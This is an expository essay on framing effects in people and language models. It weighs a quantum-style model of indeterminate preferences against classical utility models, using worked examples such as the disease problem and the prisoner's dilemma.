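# Framing effects in language models: indeterminate preferences or a fixed utility function?

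## Framing effects and how a language model makes a choice

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options and outcomes in different words. The standard example is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students imagined that the United States faced a disease that would kill 600 people, and chose between two plans for fighting it. Under Program A, "200 people will be saved", while Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of the 152 students who read this version, 72% chose the certain option, Program A. Another 155 students read the same story with the plans described by the number of deaths. Under Program C, "400 people will die", while Program D carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all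 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option, Program C.

At least some language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, shift in the same direction. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models a close copy of the disease problem and three similar problems. The models chose the certain option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. Researchers disagree about whether the models have settled preferences that the wording disturbs or have no settled preference until someone asks.

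### Why one utility function cannot produce both choices

Programs A and C have the same outcome, because if 400 of the 600 people at risk die, 200 survive. The two gambles are also equivalent. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Under the usual rule for gambles, expected utility, a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

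If u(n) is the utility of n survivors, we can set u(0) = 0 and u(600) = 1 because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary. The gamble is then worth 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, and the certain option is worth u(200). A cautious person might have u(200) = 0.5 and take the certain option, while someone with u(200) = 0.2 would gamble. Neither is making a mistake; *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) calls risk aversion "a taste, not an error". But u(200) is a single number, so it cannot be above 1/3 when the outcome is described as "200 saved" and below 1/3 when it is described as "400 die".

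Each student saw only one version, so the inconsistency is between the groups, not within any one student's answers. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other wording, give or take sampling error. Random mistakes don't explain this, since mistakes unrelated to the wording would produce the same percentages in both groups. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) later called such departures from rational choice "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". They named the broken rule invariance, which says that different descriptions of one problem should lead to the same preference. Theorists had found this rule so obvious that they mostly assumed it without stating it.

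Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation is prospect theory, which holds that people value gains and losses from a reference point, rather than outcomes as such, and that the wording helps to set this point. Each further life saved adds less value than the last, so saving 200 people is worth more than a third as much as saving 600, and people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving 600. Each further death also counts for less than the last, so 400 deaths are more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and people prefer a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths to 400 certain deaths. An agent like this can have a definite preference under each wording, but it has no single preference over outcomes that stays the same when the wording changes.

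The effect has held up, but at a smaller size. Gaines cites a replication by 36 teams whose estimate was between 53% and 67% of the original effect. His own version, run with 1,000 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic, found a gap of only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. But most other replications from that period found effects at least as large as the 36 teams did.

A more awkward objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, and a reader who takes it to mean "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer Program A. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, tested this with 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between options that described both the good and the bad outcomes. Mismatched descriptions explained part of the framing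 effect, but an effect remained when the descriptions were complete, so the omitted outcomes probably account for some but not all of the original 50-point gap.

### Framing effects, order effects and prompt sensitivity

A rewording counts as a framing effect only if the facts stay the same. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe in their 1986 paper, 18% of respondents preferred radiation to surgery when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the matching death rates. Experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. This difference is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because the longer question raises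 a possible harm that the shorter one leaves out.

An order effect occurs when an earlier question changes people's answers to a later one. In December 2008, Pew used the same wording to ask everyone whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Of those who had just been asked whether they approved of President George W. Bush, 88% were dissatisfied, compared with 78% of those who had not. The order of the questions hardly affected approval of Bush.

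Prompt sensitivity, a broader term than "framing effect", means any change in a language model's output caused by a change of wording, format or labels that leaves the task the same. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each of their scenarios, keeping every number and the gain or loss wording. The size of the framing gap still varied between versions, by as little as 7 points in one model and as much as 50 in another. By these definitions, a framing effect in a model is a case of prompt sensitivity. The harder question is whether "400 people will die" affects something like a preference or only the statistics of the text that follows.

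### Unknown preferences and preferences that do not yet exist

Utilities come from choices, or from judgements about choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order represent that ranking. To learn how far apart the cities are in utility, we can offer the person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. For a finite set of options, an ordinal ranking exists exactly when the agent can compare every pair and the comparisons never run in a circle.

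Philosophers mostly take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, while many economists take it to be only the choice behaviour or the disposition to choose. Experiments on language models record choices, so the second definition is enough for them, and it leaves open whether a model judges anything.

All of this assumes that a preference exists before it is measured, even if an observer doesn't know it. Economists usually make the same assumption when they model uncertainty about other people. Following John Harsanyi, they treat each player as having a definite type that the player knows and others must guess, so the probabilities in the model reflect the observer's ignorance. *Type Indeterminacy* (Lambert Mogiliansky, Zamir and Zwirn, 2018; first published in a journal in 2009) proposes that preferences can also be indeterminate, meaning that they have no definite value until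 the act of choosing produces one. For example, a waiter may be equally uncertain about what two diners will order, even though one has already decided on the fish and the other will form a preference only when asked.

The idea that people construct preferences when asked for them is older than this theory and does not depend on it. The theory gives that idea a mathematical form borrowed from quantum measurement. This form matters only if it leads to different predictions, and for a single question it does not. Zwirn (2024), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, derives the same probabilities for one isolated decision that an ordinary model of a hidden preference would give. The two accounts can make different predictions only when one question follows another. For a language model, it is therefore important to know what carries over from one question to the next.

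### How a language model chooses

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on stored numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. A prompt, the text a user supplies, changes only the context and the activity inside the network (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the prompt is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The software then samples a token, drawing it at random according to these probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model runs again on the longer text. If the software drew "all", the probability of "the" is now 0.77. The model builds a whole answer this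 way, one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has already produced.

To have a model choose between two options, researchers label the options A and B and ask for a single letter. If the token probabilities are visible, they only need to compare the probability of "A" with that of "B". Otherwise, they run the same prompt many times and count the answers. Chandramouli and Gernand ran every version of every scenario 30 times per model under each condition, and shuffled which option was labeled A so that a preference for one letter would not be mistaken for a preference for one option.

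A setting called temperature affects how much a model's answers vary from run to run. The network produces a score for each token. The online chapter *Sampling* gives the usual rule for turning these scores into probabilities, which is to divide each score by the temperature T, take the exponential, and scale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that at T = 1 a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.94 and 0.06, and at T = 2 they become about 0.67 and 0.33. As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely letter approaches 1. A model that answers "A" in 30 runs out of 30 may therefore strongly favor A, or it may just have been run at a low temperature, which makes results hard to interpret when a study doesn't report the setting.

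Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model also samples each token of this reasoning at random, so the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning it happened to produce. Estimating how often the model gives each answer overall therefore usually requires repeated runs.

Randomness in sampling fits a model with stable utilities and some noise just as well as it fits a model with no preference at all, so it does not by itself show that preferences are indeterminate. Before the draw there is no answer, only a probability for each possible token, and the weights and the prompt have already fixed those probabilities. A loaded die also has only probabilities before it is rolled, and describing it doesn't require quantum mathematics.

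### Fresh and continued conversations

Information from one exchange reaches the next only if it is included in the model's input. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the software sends the earlier messages and the model's answers along with the new question. OpenAI can also store the history on its servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the earlier text still goes into the model as input.

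In a fresh conversation, the model receives the question and perhaps standing instructions from the developer. In a continued one, it also receives a transcript of the earlier turns. Asking a question 30 times in fresh conversations gives 30 independent draws from one set of probabilities, and if the answers differ, that shows only that no answer had a probability of 1. When the question is asked twice in one conversation, however, the first answer may change the probabilities for the second. An order effect can appear only when the same conversation contains two questions, either in separate turns or in a single prompt.

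This gives researchers a control that they do not have with people. Pew cannot make a survey respondent forget the question about Bush, so it needs a separate group for each question order. A researcher can return a model to the same starting point as often as needed, and can write into the transcript an answer that the model never gave. But in a continued conversation, the earlier answer is still part of the model's input. If the model repeats that answer, the first answer may have settled a preference, or the model may simply be copying the earlier letter.

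There are three competing explanations of framing effects in language models. The first is that a model has fixed utilities over outcomes but makes random errors when it chooses, so the gap between its choices under different framings is a distortion of a real, stable preference. The second is that different words produce different token probabilities, as they do for any text, and preferences are not needed to explain the effect. The third is that the model's preference is indeterminate until the wording of a question settles it, and the model's answer then changes the probabilities of its later answers.

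## The model of indeterminate preferences

Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues describe indeterminate preferences using quantum mechanics' rules for calculating probabilities, and nothing else from the theory. Zwirn restated their model in 2024. *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework* (Aerts, Haven and Sozzo, 2016) applies the same rules to choices with unknown odds and describes the mathematics as "free from any physical connotation or interpretation".

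### States, questions and answers

For a question with two possible answers, such as whether to cooperate or defect in a game, the model represents each answer as a line and the agent's state as an arrow of length 1. The two lines are perpendicular, and the arrow starts where they cross. The distance the arrow extends along the "cooperate" line is the amplitude for cooperating, and the square of that amplitude is the probability that the agent cooperates. The same rule applies to defecting, and by Pythagoras's theorem the two probabilities add up to 1. If the arrow is 30 degrees from the "cooperate" line, the amplitude is cos 30° (about 0.87) for cooperating and sin 30° (0.5) for defecting, so the agent cooperates with probability 75% and defects with probability 25%.

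Physicists call an arrow that lies between the two lines a superposition. Zwirn advises readers not to try to understand this state in ordinary terms. The earlier paper helps a little more by borrowing the philosopher Karl Popper's notion of propensities. Readers can imagine several tendencies to act that coexist in a person who has not yet decided, all of which influence the eventual choice.

Answering a question changes the state. The arrow moves onto the line for the answer the agent gives, a change known as projection or collapse. If someone repeats the question immediately, the arrow is already on that line, so the agent gives the same answer with certainty. The theory covers only choices with this property, called repeatability, because other choices don't count as measurements.

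The answers to some questions determine only part of the state. Three fruits have six possible rankings, so a full description of someone's taste in them needs six perpendicular directions, one per ranking. If the person picks the pear, the state moves to the part of this space in which the pear comes first, but the relative odds of "pear, apple, banana" and "pear, banana, apple" stay the same. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues call this the minimal perturbation principle. They admit that it is a strong assumption, because looking for a favourite might lead a person to rank all three fruits, or might change the earlier leanings altogether.

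### Commuting and non-commuting questions

The model's predictions for two questions depend on whether the questions commute, meaning that the answer probabilities are the same in either order. We can't tell from the mathematics alone whether a real pair of questions commutes. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues find it plausible that a choice between a week in Tunisia and a week in Italy commutes with a choice between shares in two telephone companies, but they call it an empirical matter.

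Answers to commuting questions can still be correlated. In one of their numerical examples, people choose between two options in situation B and then between two options in situation A. Half of them pick the first option in B, and three quarters of this half also pick the first option in A. Only one quarter of the other half do. The answer in B therefore helps predict the answer in A, but the overall share picking the first option in A is 50%, the same as if nobody had been asked about B.

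When all questions commute, the theory is the same as Harsanyi's, and an agent's type is a complete list of answers. These types are mutually exclusive, so an agent who would take the Italian holiday and the first company's shares has a different type from one who would take the Italian holiday and the second company's shares.

The lines for two non-commuting questions lie on the same sheet of paper, but one pair is rotated relative to the other. An arrow along a line of the first question is therefore at an angle to both lines of the second. This means that an agent who is certain of their answer to the first question is uncertain about the second, and answering the second moves the arrow off the first question's line. A list of fixed answers cannot describe this agent. The theory gives no joint probability for the answers to the two questions, and a single question that asks for both answers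 at once is not a measurement in the model. Types are also no longer mutually exclusive, since an agent who is wholly of one type with respect to the first question can become either type when asked the second.

Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues imagine an agent who chooses among four items, a, b, c and d, but can compare at most three at a time. Each choice is consistent with the one immediately before it, but the agent may pick a from {a, b, c}, then b from {b, c, d}, and then c from {a, c}. The last choice contradicts the first because the choice in between changed the agent's state. The agent can rank any three of the items but has no ranking of all four, so no single utility function over the four can reproduce its choices.

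The difference from Harsanyi's model also appears in games. *An Exploration of Type Indeterminacy in Strategic Decision-making* (Busemeyer and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2009) shows that the two models are equivalent when two players each make one simultaneous move. It then adds an earlier stage in which the players can make promises that don't directly affect the payoffs. In its example, the promise changes how an indeterminate player acts afterwards, while the standard model predicts no effect. *An Empirical Test of Type-Indeterminacy in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Busemeyer, Kvam and Lambert-Mogiliansky, 2014) reports an experiment on a version of this, in which people could promise to cooperate with one person and then played a game with somebody else. Those who had made a promise cooperated more. The indeterminacy model fitted the results "reasonably well" and the classical model used for comparison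 did not, although making a promise may simply put people in a more cooperative mood.

### The interference term

The model of indeterminate preferences differs from a model with fixed types by one term in an equation. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues introduce this difference with a puzzle about dangerous work. Employees in risky industries, such as nuclear power, often neglect safety rules, even though they could typically estimate the risks correctly before they joined. Psychologists explain this by cognitive dissonance, a discomfort that people relieve by changing their beliefs. An employee who thinks of himself as smart and knows he chose a dangerous job may decide that there is no danger.

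The model compares two situations. In one, management imposes a dangerous task and the workers decide only whether to use safety equipment. In the other, the workers first choose between a new, dangerous job and their safe routine. Those who take the new job then decide about the equipment, and those who turn it down say whether they would have used it. Everyone answers the equipment question in both situations, so careless people choosing the dangerous job can't explain a difference in answers between the situations.

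Let λ₁ be a worker's amplitude for taking the dangerous job and λ₂ the amplitude for staying. Let μ₁ be the amplitude for using the equipment once the worker has taken the job, and μ₂ the amplitude once the worker has decided to stay. If the job choice comes first, there are two routes to "use the equipment", and their probabilities add up in the ordinary way:

λ₁²μ₁² + λ₂²μ₂²

If nobody asks about the job, the worker's state has not settled on either route. The rule is then to add the amplitudes first and square the sum afterwards:

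(λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂)² = λ₁²μ₁² + λ₂²μ₂² + 2λ₁λ₂μ₁μ₂

The last term, 2λ₁λ₂μ₁μ₂, is the interference term. It is the difference between the probability of an answer when its question is asked directly and the probability of that answer when another question is settled first. The term can be negative because amplitudes can be negative. It is zero if the worker was already certain about the job, because λ₁ or λ₂ is then zero.

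The paper's example uses simple numbers to show how large the interference term can be. Suppose that every worker would use the equipment if asked directly, and that given the choice of job, 25% would take the dangerous one and 75% would stay. The state then lies exactly on the "use" line, and a 75% chance of staying puts the "stay" line 30 degrees away from it. A worker who has decided to stay is therefore 75% likely to favour the equipment, and a worker who has taken the dangerous job is 25% likely to. After the job choice, the share who favour the equipment is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5%. The interference term is the 37.5-point difference between this share and the 100% who would use the equipment if asked directly.

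If each worker had fixed answers to both questions, the share would be 100% in both situations, because choosing a job would reveal one answer without changing either. A classical account has to add that the job choice changed some workers' minds. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens did this by assuming that workers choose the beliefs about the risk that make them most comfortable. The indeterminacy model involves no self-deception. The proposed explanation is that the job decision draws on an abstract idea of risk and the equipment decision on an emotional reaction to concrete danger, and that a person cannot have definite attitudes of both kinds at once.

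In the simple two-dimensional version, the probability of using the equipment after taking the dangerous job must equal the probability of taking the dangerous job after deciding to use the equipment, since both depend on the same angle. Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues do not expect such equalities to hold in general, and a model with more dimensions, in which each answer covers several directions, need not satisfy them. They also accept that many effects of one choice on the next have nothing to do with indeterminacy. For example, addiction changes later preferences, and someone who has just bought a car has less use for a train ticket. They intend the model for cases where nothing about the earlier choice would justify a change.

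### Framing as a first question

The model treats framing effects as order effects, even though a framing experiment usually asks each person only one question. It splits the decision into two steps, following Kahneman and Tversky's remark that people evaluate mental representations rather than objects or descriptions. The person first settles on a way of seeing the problem, then chooses. Zwirn treats both steps as measurements, though the experiment records only the result of the second. The wording determines which ways of seeing the problem are available, so two wordings amount to two different first questions, and each can leave the person in a different state when they choose.

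Both papers apply this to experiments that the psychologist Dean Pruitt ran with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. One group saw the usual table:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 each | You get 0, other gets 4 |
| **You defect** | You get 4, other gets 0 | 1 each |

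Another group saw what each move gives to each player:

| | For me | For the other player |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 3 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 |

The games are identical. For example, if you cooperate and the other player defects, you get 0 from your own move and 0 from theirs, while they get 1 from their own move and 3 from yours, for a total of 4. But Pruitt found that players cooperated much more with the second presentation, known as the decomposed form. The economist Reinhard Selten's explanation was that players analyzed the games too superficially to notice they were the same.

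In the indeterminacy account, someone who sees the usual table comes to regard the game as either an artificial exercise with small stakes or a real-life dilemma, while someone who sees the decomposed form comes to see it as a test of either generosity or smartness. Zwirn calls these descriptions arbitrary and does not claim that they are psychologically accurate. Whatever the representations are, cooperation under a given presentation equals cooperation with no presentation minus that presentation's interference term. A framing effect occurs when the two presentations' interference terms differ.

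Pruitt's finding can also be explained without indeterminate preferences. In *Cooperation in the Decomposed Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pincus and Bixenstine (1977) showed some participants a decomposed form alone and others a decomposed form next to the usual table. They concluded that decomposing the game reveals information that is hard to grasp from the table. A player with stable preferences could cooperate more because the decomposed form makes clear how much a cooperative move gives the other player.

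The effect is also less uniform than the theoretical papers suggest. Keiffer and Deutsch, in *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, report that when Pruitt ran repeated trials of one game, two decomposed versions raised cooperation and a third lowered it. In their own experiment, participants played 30 rounds against a fixed program that they believed was another person. When the program always cooperated, players cooperated in about 17 rounds with the usual table, and in about 26, 9 and 6 rounds with three decomposed forms. When it copied the player's previous move, the form that had produced 26 cooperative rounds produced only about 14, against 22 for the usual table. Each average comes from only six people, so the exact figures mean little, but the effect of a presentation depended on which decomposition the players saw and on how their partner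 behaved. Zwirn restricts the theory to single choices without strategy, so evidence from repeated play bears on it only indirectly.

The published illustration also has a problem. In the preprint of their paper, Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues suppose that 80% of players who see the usual table regard the game as a small-stakes exercise and cooperate with probability 30%, while the other 20% regard it as a real dilemma and cooperate with probability 70%. Overall cooperation is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38%. With the decomposed form, 40% see a test of generosity and always cooperate, and 60% see a test of smartness and never do, so overall cooperation is 40%. The framing effect is therefore 2 points, much smaller than the dramatic difference that Pruitt reported. Yet the preprint gives cooperation as 36 points higher with the usual table. That figure is the difference between the two interference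 terms, and the effect is in the wrong direction.

The numbers also don't fit a single agent. The interference term for the usual table is 2 × √(0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7), or about 37 points, so the cooperation rate with no presentation would be 38% + 37% = 75%. For the decomposed form the term is zero, and the rate with no presentation would be 40%. But both cases start from the same initial state, which can have only one such rate. Zwirn repeats the formulas without the numbers and allows complex amplitudes, which would remove the contradiction. The rate with no presentation could then be 40% in both cases, but the interference term for the usual table would shrink from 37 points to 2.

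### An example that works, and the 50-point limit

In one consistent example, all angles are measured from the "cooperate" line, and the probability of moving from one direction to another is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The agent's state is at 30 degrees, so it cooperates 75% of the time when no frame intervenes. One presentation offers two representations, at 15 and 105 degrees, and another offers two at 60 and 150 degrees.

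| Presentation | Through the first representation | Through the second | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 75% |
| Frame at 15° | 0.933 × 0.933 = 0.8705 | 0.067 × 0.067 = 0.0045 | 87.5% |
| Frame at 60° | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 37.5% |

A single initial state produces a framing effect of 50 points. The frame at 15 degrees lies between the state and the "cooperate" line and raises cooperation above the unframed rate. The frame at 60 degrees moves the state away from the line.

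No choice of angles can produce a larger gap than this. For a state at angle s and a frame at angle f, the two routes to cooperation add up to

P = cos²(s − f) cos²f + sin²(s − f) sin²f

Replacing each squared cosine with half of 1 + cos of the doubled angle, and each squared sine with half of 1 − cos of it, gives

P = ½ [1 + cos(2s − 2f) cos 2f]

The product of two cosines is half the sum of the cosines of the difference and the sum of their angles, so this becomes

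P = ½ + ¼ cos 2s + ¼ cos(2s − 4f)

Only the last term depends on the frame, and it must lie between −¼ and ¼. The probabilities under two frames can therefore differ by at most 50 percentage points, whatever the initial state. If no individual's probability can shift by more than 50 points, neither can the group average, even if people start from different states and see the problem in different ways.

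The original disease problem, with 72% against 22%, has a gap of 50 points, which is exactly this limit. The true gap could be larger or smaller because of sampling error, but the two-dimensional model fits the reported percentages with an unframed rate of 44%. It cannot produce the largest shift that Chandramouli and Gernand measured in language models, which was 79 points.

When the two percentages differ by 50 points or less, the model has the opposite problem, because some state and some pair of frames will always reproduce them exactly. The model uses three angles, one for the state and one for each frame, to account for two observed numbers. The unframed rate would be a useful third number, but Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues call the unframed situation hypothetical, and it is hard to see how anyone could pose a problem without presenting it in some way. A framing effect on its own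 therefore cannot confirm the two-dimensional model, though a very large one can refute it. Recording the answers to both questions allows sharper predictions, as in the QQ equality and a two-group experiment that Zwirn proposes.

### More ways of seeing the problem

The limit is higher if a frame can offer more than two representations. Suppose there are n. With no frame, the amplitude for cooperating is a sum of n contributions, one through each representation, and the probability is the square of that sum. With a frame, the probability is the sum of the squares of the n contributions. The square of a sum of n numbers is at most n times the sum of their squares, so the framed probability of cooperating is at least 1/n of the unframed probability. The same holds for defecting.

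If the unframed rate of cooperation is p, a frame can therefore lower it no lower than p/n and raise it no higher than 1 − (1 − p)/n. These limits are 1 − 1/n apart, whatever p is. In the example above, n is 2 and p is 75%, so the limits are 37.5% and 87.5%, which are the rates the two frames produced. The argument also works for complex amplitudes.

An agent whose state lies exactly on the "cooperate" line can reach the full gap. One frame includes this line among its representations, so it leaves the state unchanged and produces 100% cooperation. The other frame has n representations, all equally far from the line. The agent settles on each with probability 1/n and then cooperates with probability 1/n, so its total probability of cooperating is 1/n. The gap can therefore be 67 points with three representations, 75 with four, and 80 with five, and the last is just enough for the 79-point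 shift.

Adding dimensions makes the model harder to prove wrong. In n dimensions, even with real numbers only, specifying a state takes n − 1 numbers and specifying each frame takes up to n(n − 1)/2 angles. With two frames in five dimensions, the model has as many as 24 adjustable numbers, some of them redundant, to explain two percentages. Anyone who uses this version needs an independent reason to think that people, or language models, see a problem in five ways, and needs to say what the five are before looking at the data.

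Zwirn's main argument for the theory is that preferences ought to be too robust for an earlier question or presentation to change them so easily, not that the theory fits the data better. He grants that a classical model can always explain these effects on choice by supposing that the person's preference changed, but on his account there was no preference to change. This is a fair point about someone who has never thought about the problem. It is weaker for someone who has just answered a question, because in the model a second question that seems unrelated can undo a preference that the first one settled. A classical account can also give a reason for the change. In prospect theory, for instance, the wording shifts the reference point.

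### Choosing a lottery and pricing it

*Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2015) uses interference differently, to study a well-known reversal between choosing a lottery and setting a price for it. One lottery offers an 8-in-9 chance of winning 4 units of money, and another a 1-in-9 chance of winning 40. When people had to choose, 71% took the safer lottery, but only 33% put the higher price on it when asked how much they would sell each one for. Choosing and pricing are different tasks, so this is not strictly a framing effect, but it raises the same doubt about whether people have a fixed utility for each lottery.

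In this variant, the probability of preferring a lottery is the sum of a "utility factor" and an "attraction factor". The utility factor is the lottery's share of the total expected value. The safer lottery is worth 32/9 on average and the riskier one 40/9, so their utility factors are 4/9 and 5/9. The attraction factor is an interference term representing hesitation and bias. It is positive for one lottery and equally negative for the other, and it can change sign between tasks. Subtracting the utility factor from the probability of preferring the safer lottery gives an attraction factor of 0.71 − 0.44 = +0.27 in choosing and 0.33 − 0.44 = −0.11 in pricing. In the model of Lambert Mogiliansky and colleagues, by contrast, interference comes from an unanswered question, and answering it removes the term.

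Yukalov and Sornette derive an inequality that the attraction factors must satisfy for a reversal to occur, and report that it holds for all 16 pairs of lotteries in a data set from 198 participants. It was bound to hold, because they calculate each attraction factor by subtracting the utility factor from the observed percentage. When the factors are calculated this way, the inequality means only that most people chose the safer lottery and most people priced the other one higher.

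Their "quarter law" makes a real prediction because it sets the average size of the attraction factors at 0.25 before anyone looks at the data. For the pair of lotteries above, it predicts that 69% will choose the safer one, close to the observed 71%, and that 19% will price it higher, well short of the observed 33%. The 16 pairs show the same pattern, with an average size of 0.30 in choosing but only 0.12 in pricing. In two pairs, the pricing factor has the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts. The direction of the reversal may have a simpler explanation. In eye-tracking work that Yukalov and Sornette cite, people looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when setting a price.

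## Classical rivals and the tests that separate them

Framing effects can occur without indeterminate preferences. Economists and psychologists have several models of inconsistent choice that use only ordinary probability, and in all of them the agent is in some definite state before it answers. The usual framing experiment, which compares answers to two wordings, can rule out only the simplest of these models. Distinguishing the rest from the indeterminacy model requires asking at least two questions in a row, and even then one very flexible classical model can fit any result.

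### Fixed utilities with random error

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time a person judges it. Applied to choice, this gives a random utility model. The agent has fixed utilities u(A) and u(B), a random error disturbs each of them at the moment of choice, and the agent takes the option with the higher total. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability of choosing A is

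P(A) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / s)

where s is the typical size of the error in the comparison, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. R. Duncan Luce's choice rule of 1959 leads to almost the same curve. It gives each option a positive strength v, and the probability of A is its share of the total, v(A) / (v(A) + v(B)). If we write each strength as e^(u/s), this becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)) / s))

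The same formula turns a language model's scores for two tokens into probabilities, with s as the temperature. That does not show that the model has utilities, because every probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some utility difference. The formula can fail only when one set of utilities must account for choices among many options, as in the studies that fit utility functions to language models.

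Luce's formula converts the choice rates of 72% and 22% in the disease problem into utility differences of +0.94s and −1.27s. Fixed utilities with independent errors would give the same difference and the same choice rate in both frames, so these results rule out this simple version.

A defender of fixed utilities could reply that the wording changes only the amount of error. This can't explain a reversal in a single agent if the errors favour neither option, because more error moves the choice rate towards 50% but never past it. In a group, however, each wording could confuse different people, which can reverse the majority choice. Suppose that 44% of people prefer the certain option, and that the gain wording confuses only the other 56%, who then choose at random. The certain option gets 44% + 28% = 72%. If the loss wording confuses only the 44%, half of them still choose the certain option,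 which is 22% of everyone. Fixed preferences can therefore reproduce the original result, although it is hard to see why each wording would confuse only the people with one particular preference.

With language models, a more serious possibility is that the error comes from the wording rather than the individual choice. Each phrase may push the model slightly towards one option for reasons unrelated to gains and losses. Running one prompt 30 times averages out the sampling noise but not this push. To remove it, researchers need many paraphrases of each version, so they can check whether the gain and loss versions differ by more than paraphrases of the same version do. Chandramouli and Gernand's two paraphrases per scenario allow only a rough check.

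### Utilities that depend on the frame

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008) makes the frame an explicit input to choice. What an agent picks depends on the set of options and on a frame f, meaning information that should not matter to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice anyway, such as which option is the default. Adding random error gives

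P(A | f) = F(u_f(A) − u_f(B))

where F is either of the two curves above and u_f is the utility function under frame f. Prospect theory is a special case in which the frame sets the reference point.

Because this model gives each frame its own utilities, it can fit a framing gap of any size or direction. It makes predictions only when another theory specifies how the frame changes the utilities. Prospect theory does this for gains and losses, and it correctly predicts the direction of the framing effect in the disease problem.

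In the plain classical model, only the current wording affects the answer. Someone who answers the gain version first should therefore answer the loss version as if they had never seen the gain version. The indeterminacy model generally predicts a different answer to the loss version in this case, because giving the first answer changes the agent's state.

### Fixed types

Harsanyi's model can also accommodate framing if an agent's type includes an answer for each wording. Suppose 22% of people would take the certain option under either wording, 50% would take it only under the gain wording, and 28% would always gamble. Then 72% choose the certain option under the gain wording and 22% choose it under the loss wording. Half of these people violate invariance, but all of them had a definite disposition for each wording before being asked.

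Fixed types cannot produce an order effect. If everyone already has an answer to both question A and question B, the share of people who answer "yes" to A and "no" to B is the same whichever question comes first. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling in biology, cognition* (2023) gives this argument. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, extend it to types that answer partly at random, provided answering leaves the type unchanged. They call such models Bayesian. The two utility models above cannot produce an order effect either.

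### A state that changes with each answer

Nothing in classical probability requires an agent to stay the same after it answers. The most general classical model specifies

P(answer, new state | old state, question)

The agent is always in one definite state, but each question can move it to another. Tull and Ozawa prove that such a model exists for practically any data from sequences of questions. The only condition is that the probability of an answer doesn't depend on which questions come later, and any properly run experiment meets this condition.

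In the proof, the agent's state is the record of all the questions and answers so far. For two yes-or-no questions, three states are enough: "start", "yes" and "no". The agent begins at "start" and moves to "yes" or "no" after its first answer. Each state has a separate probability of a "yes" for each question, which gives the model six adjustable probabilities. An experiment that asks both questions in both orders also produces six independent numbers, so the model can fit any results exactly and makes no prediction about them.

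A language model is a process of this kind by construction. The transcript is the record, and the network computes the probability of the next answer from it. No pattern in a language model's sequence of answers could therefore rule out a classical process. Experiments can still test whether the indeterminacy model, which has far fewer adjustable numbers, describes the answers well. In two dimensions with real amplitudes, two angles determine all six numbers.

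### Why a framing gap cannot decide

The indeterminacy model's own calculation for a framed choice is a classical one. If r stands for a way of seeing the problem, then

P(cooperate | frame) = sum over r of P(r | frame) × P(cooperate | r)

This formula gave the cooperation rates of 87.5% and 37.5% in the earlier example with frames at 15 and 60 degrees. Both rates could equally describe an ordinary population in which the presentation affects how people see the game, which in turn affects how they play.

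The theory is distinctive in deriving both sets of probabilities from one initial state, but a framing experiment never reveals that state directly. A classical mixture also has no 50-point limit, so it is consistent with a gap of any size.

### Asking the same question again

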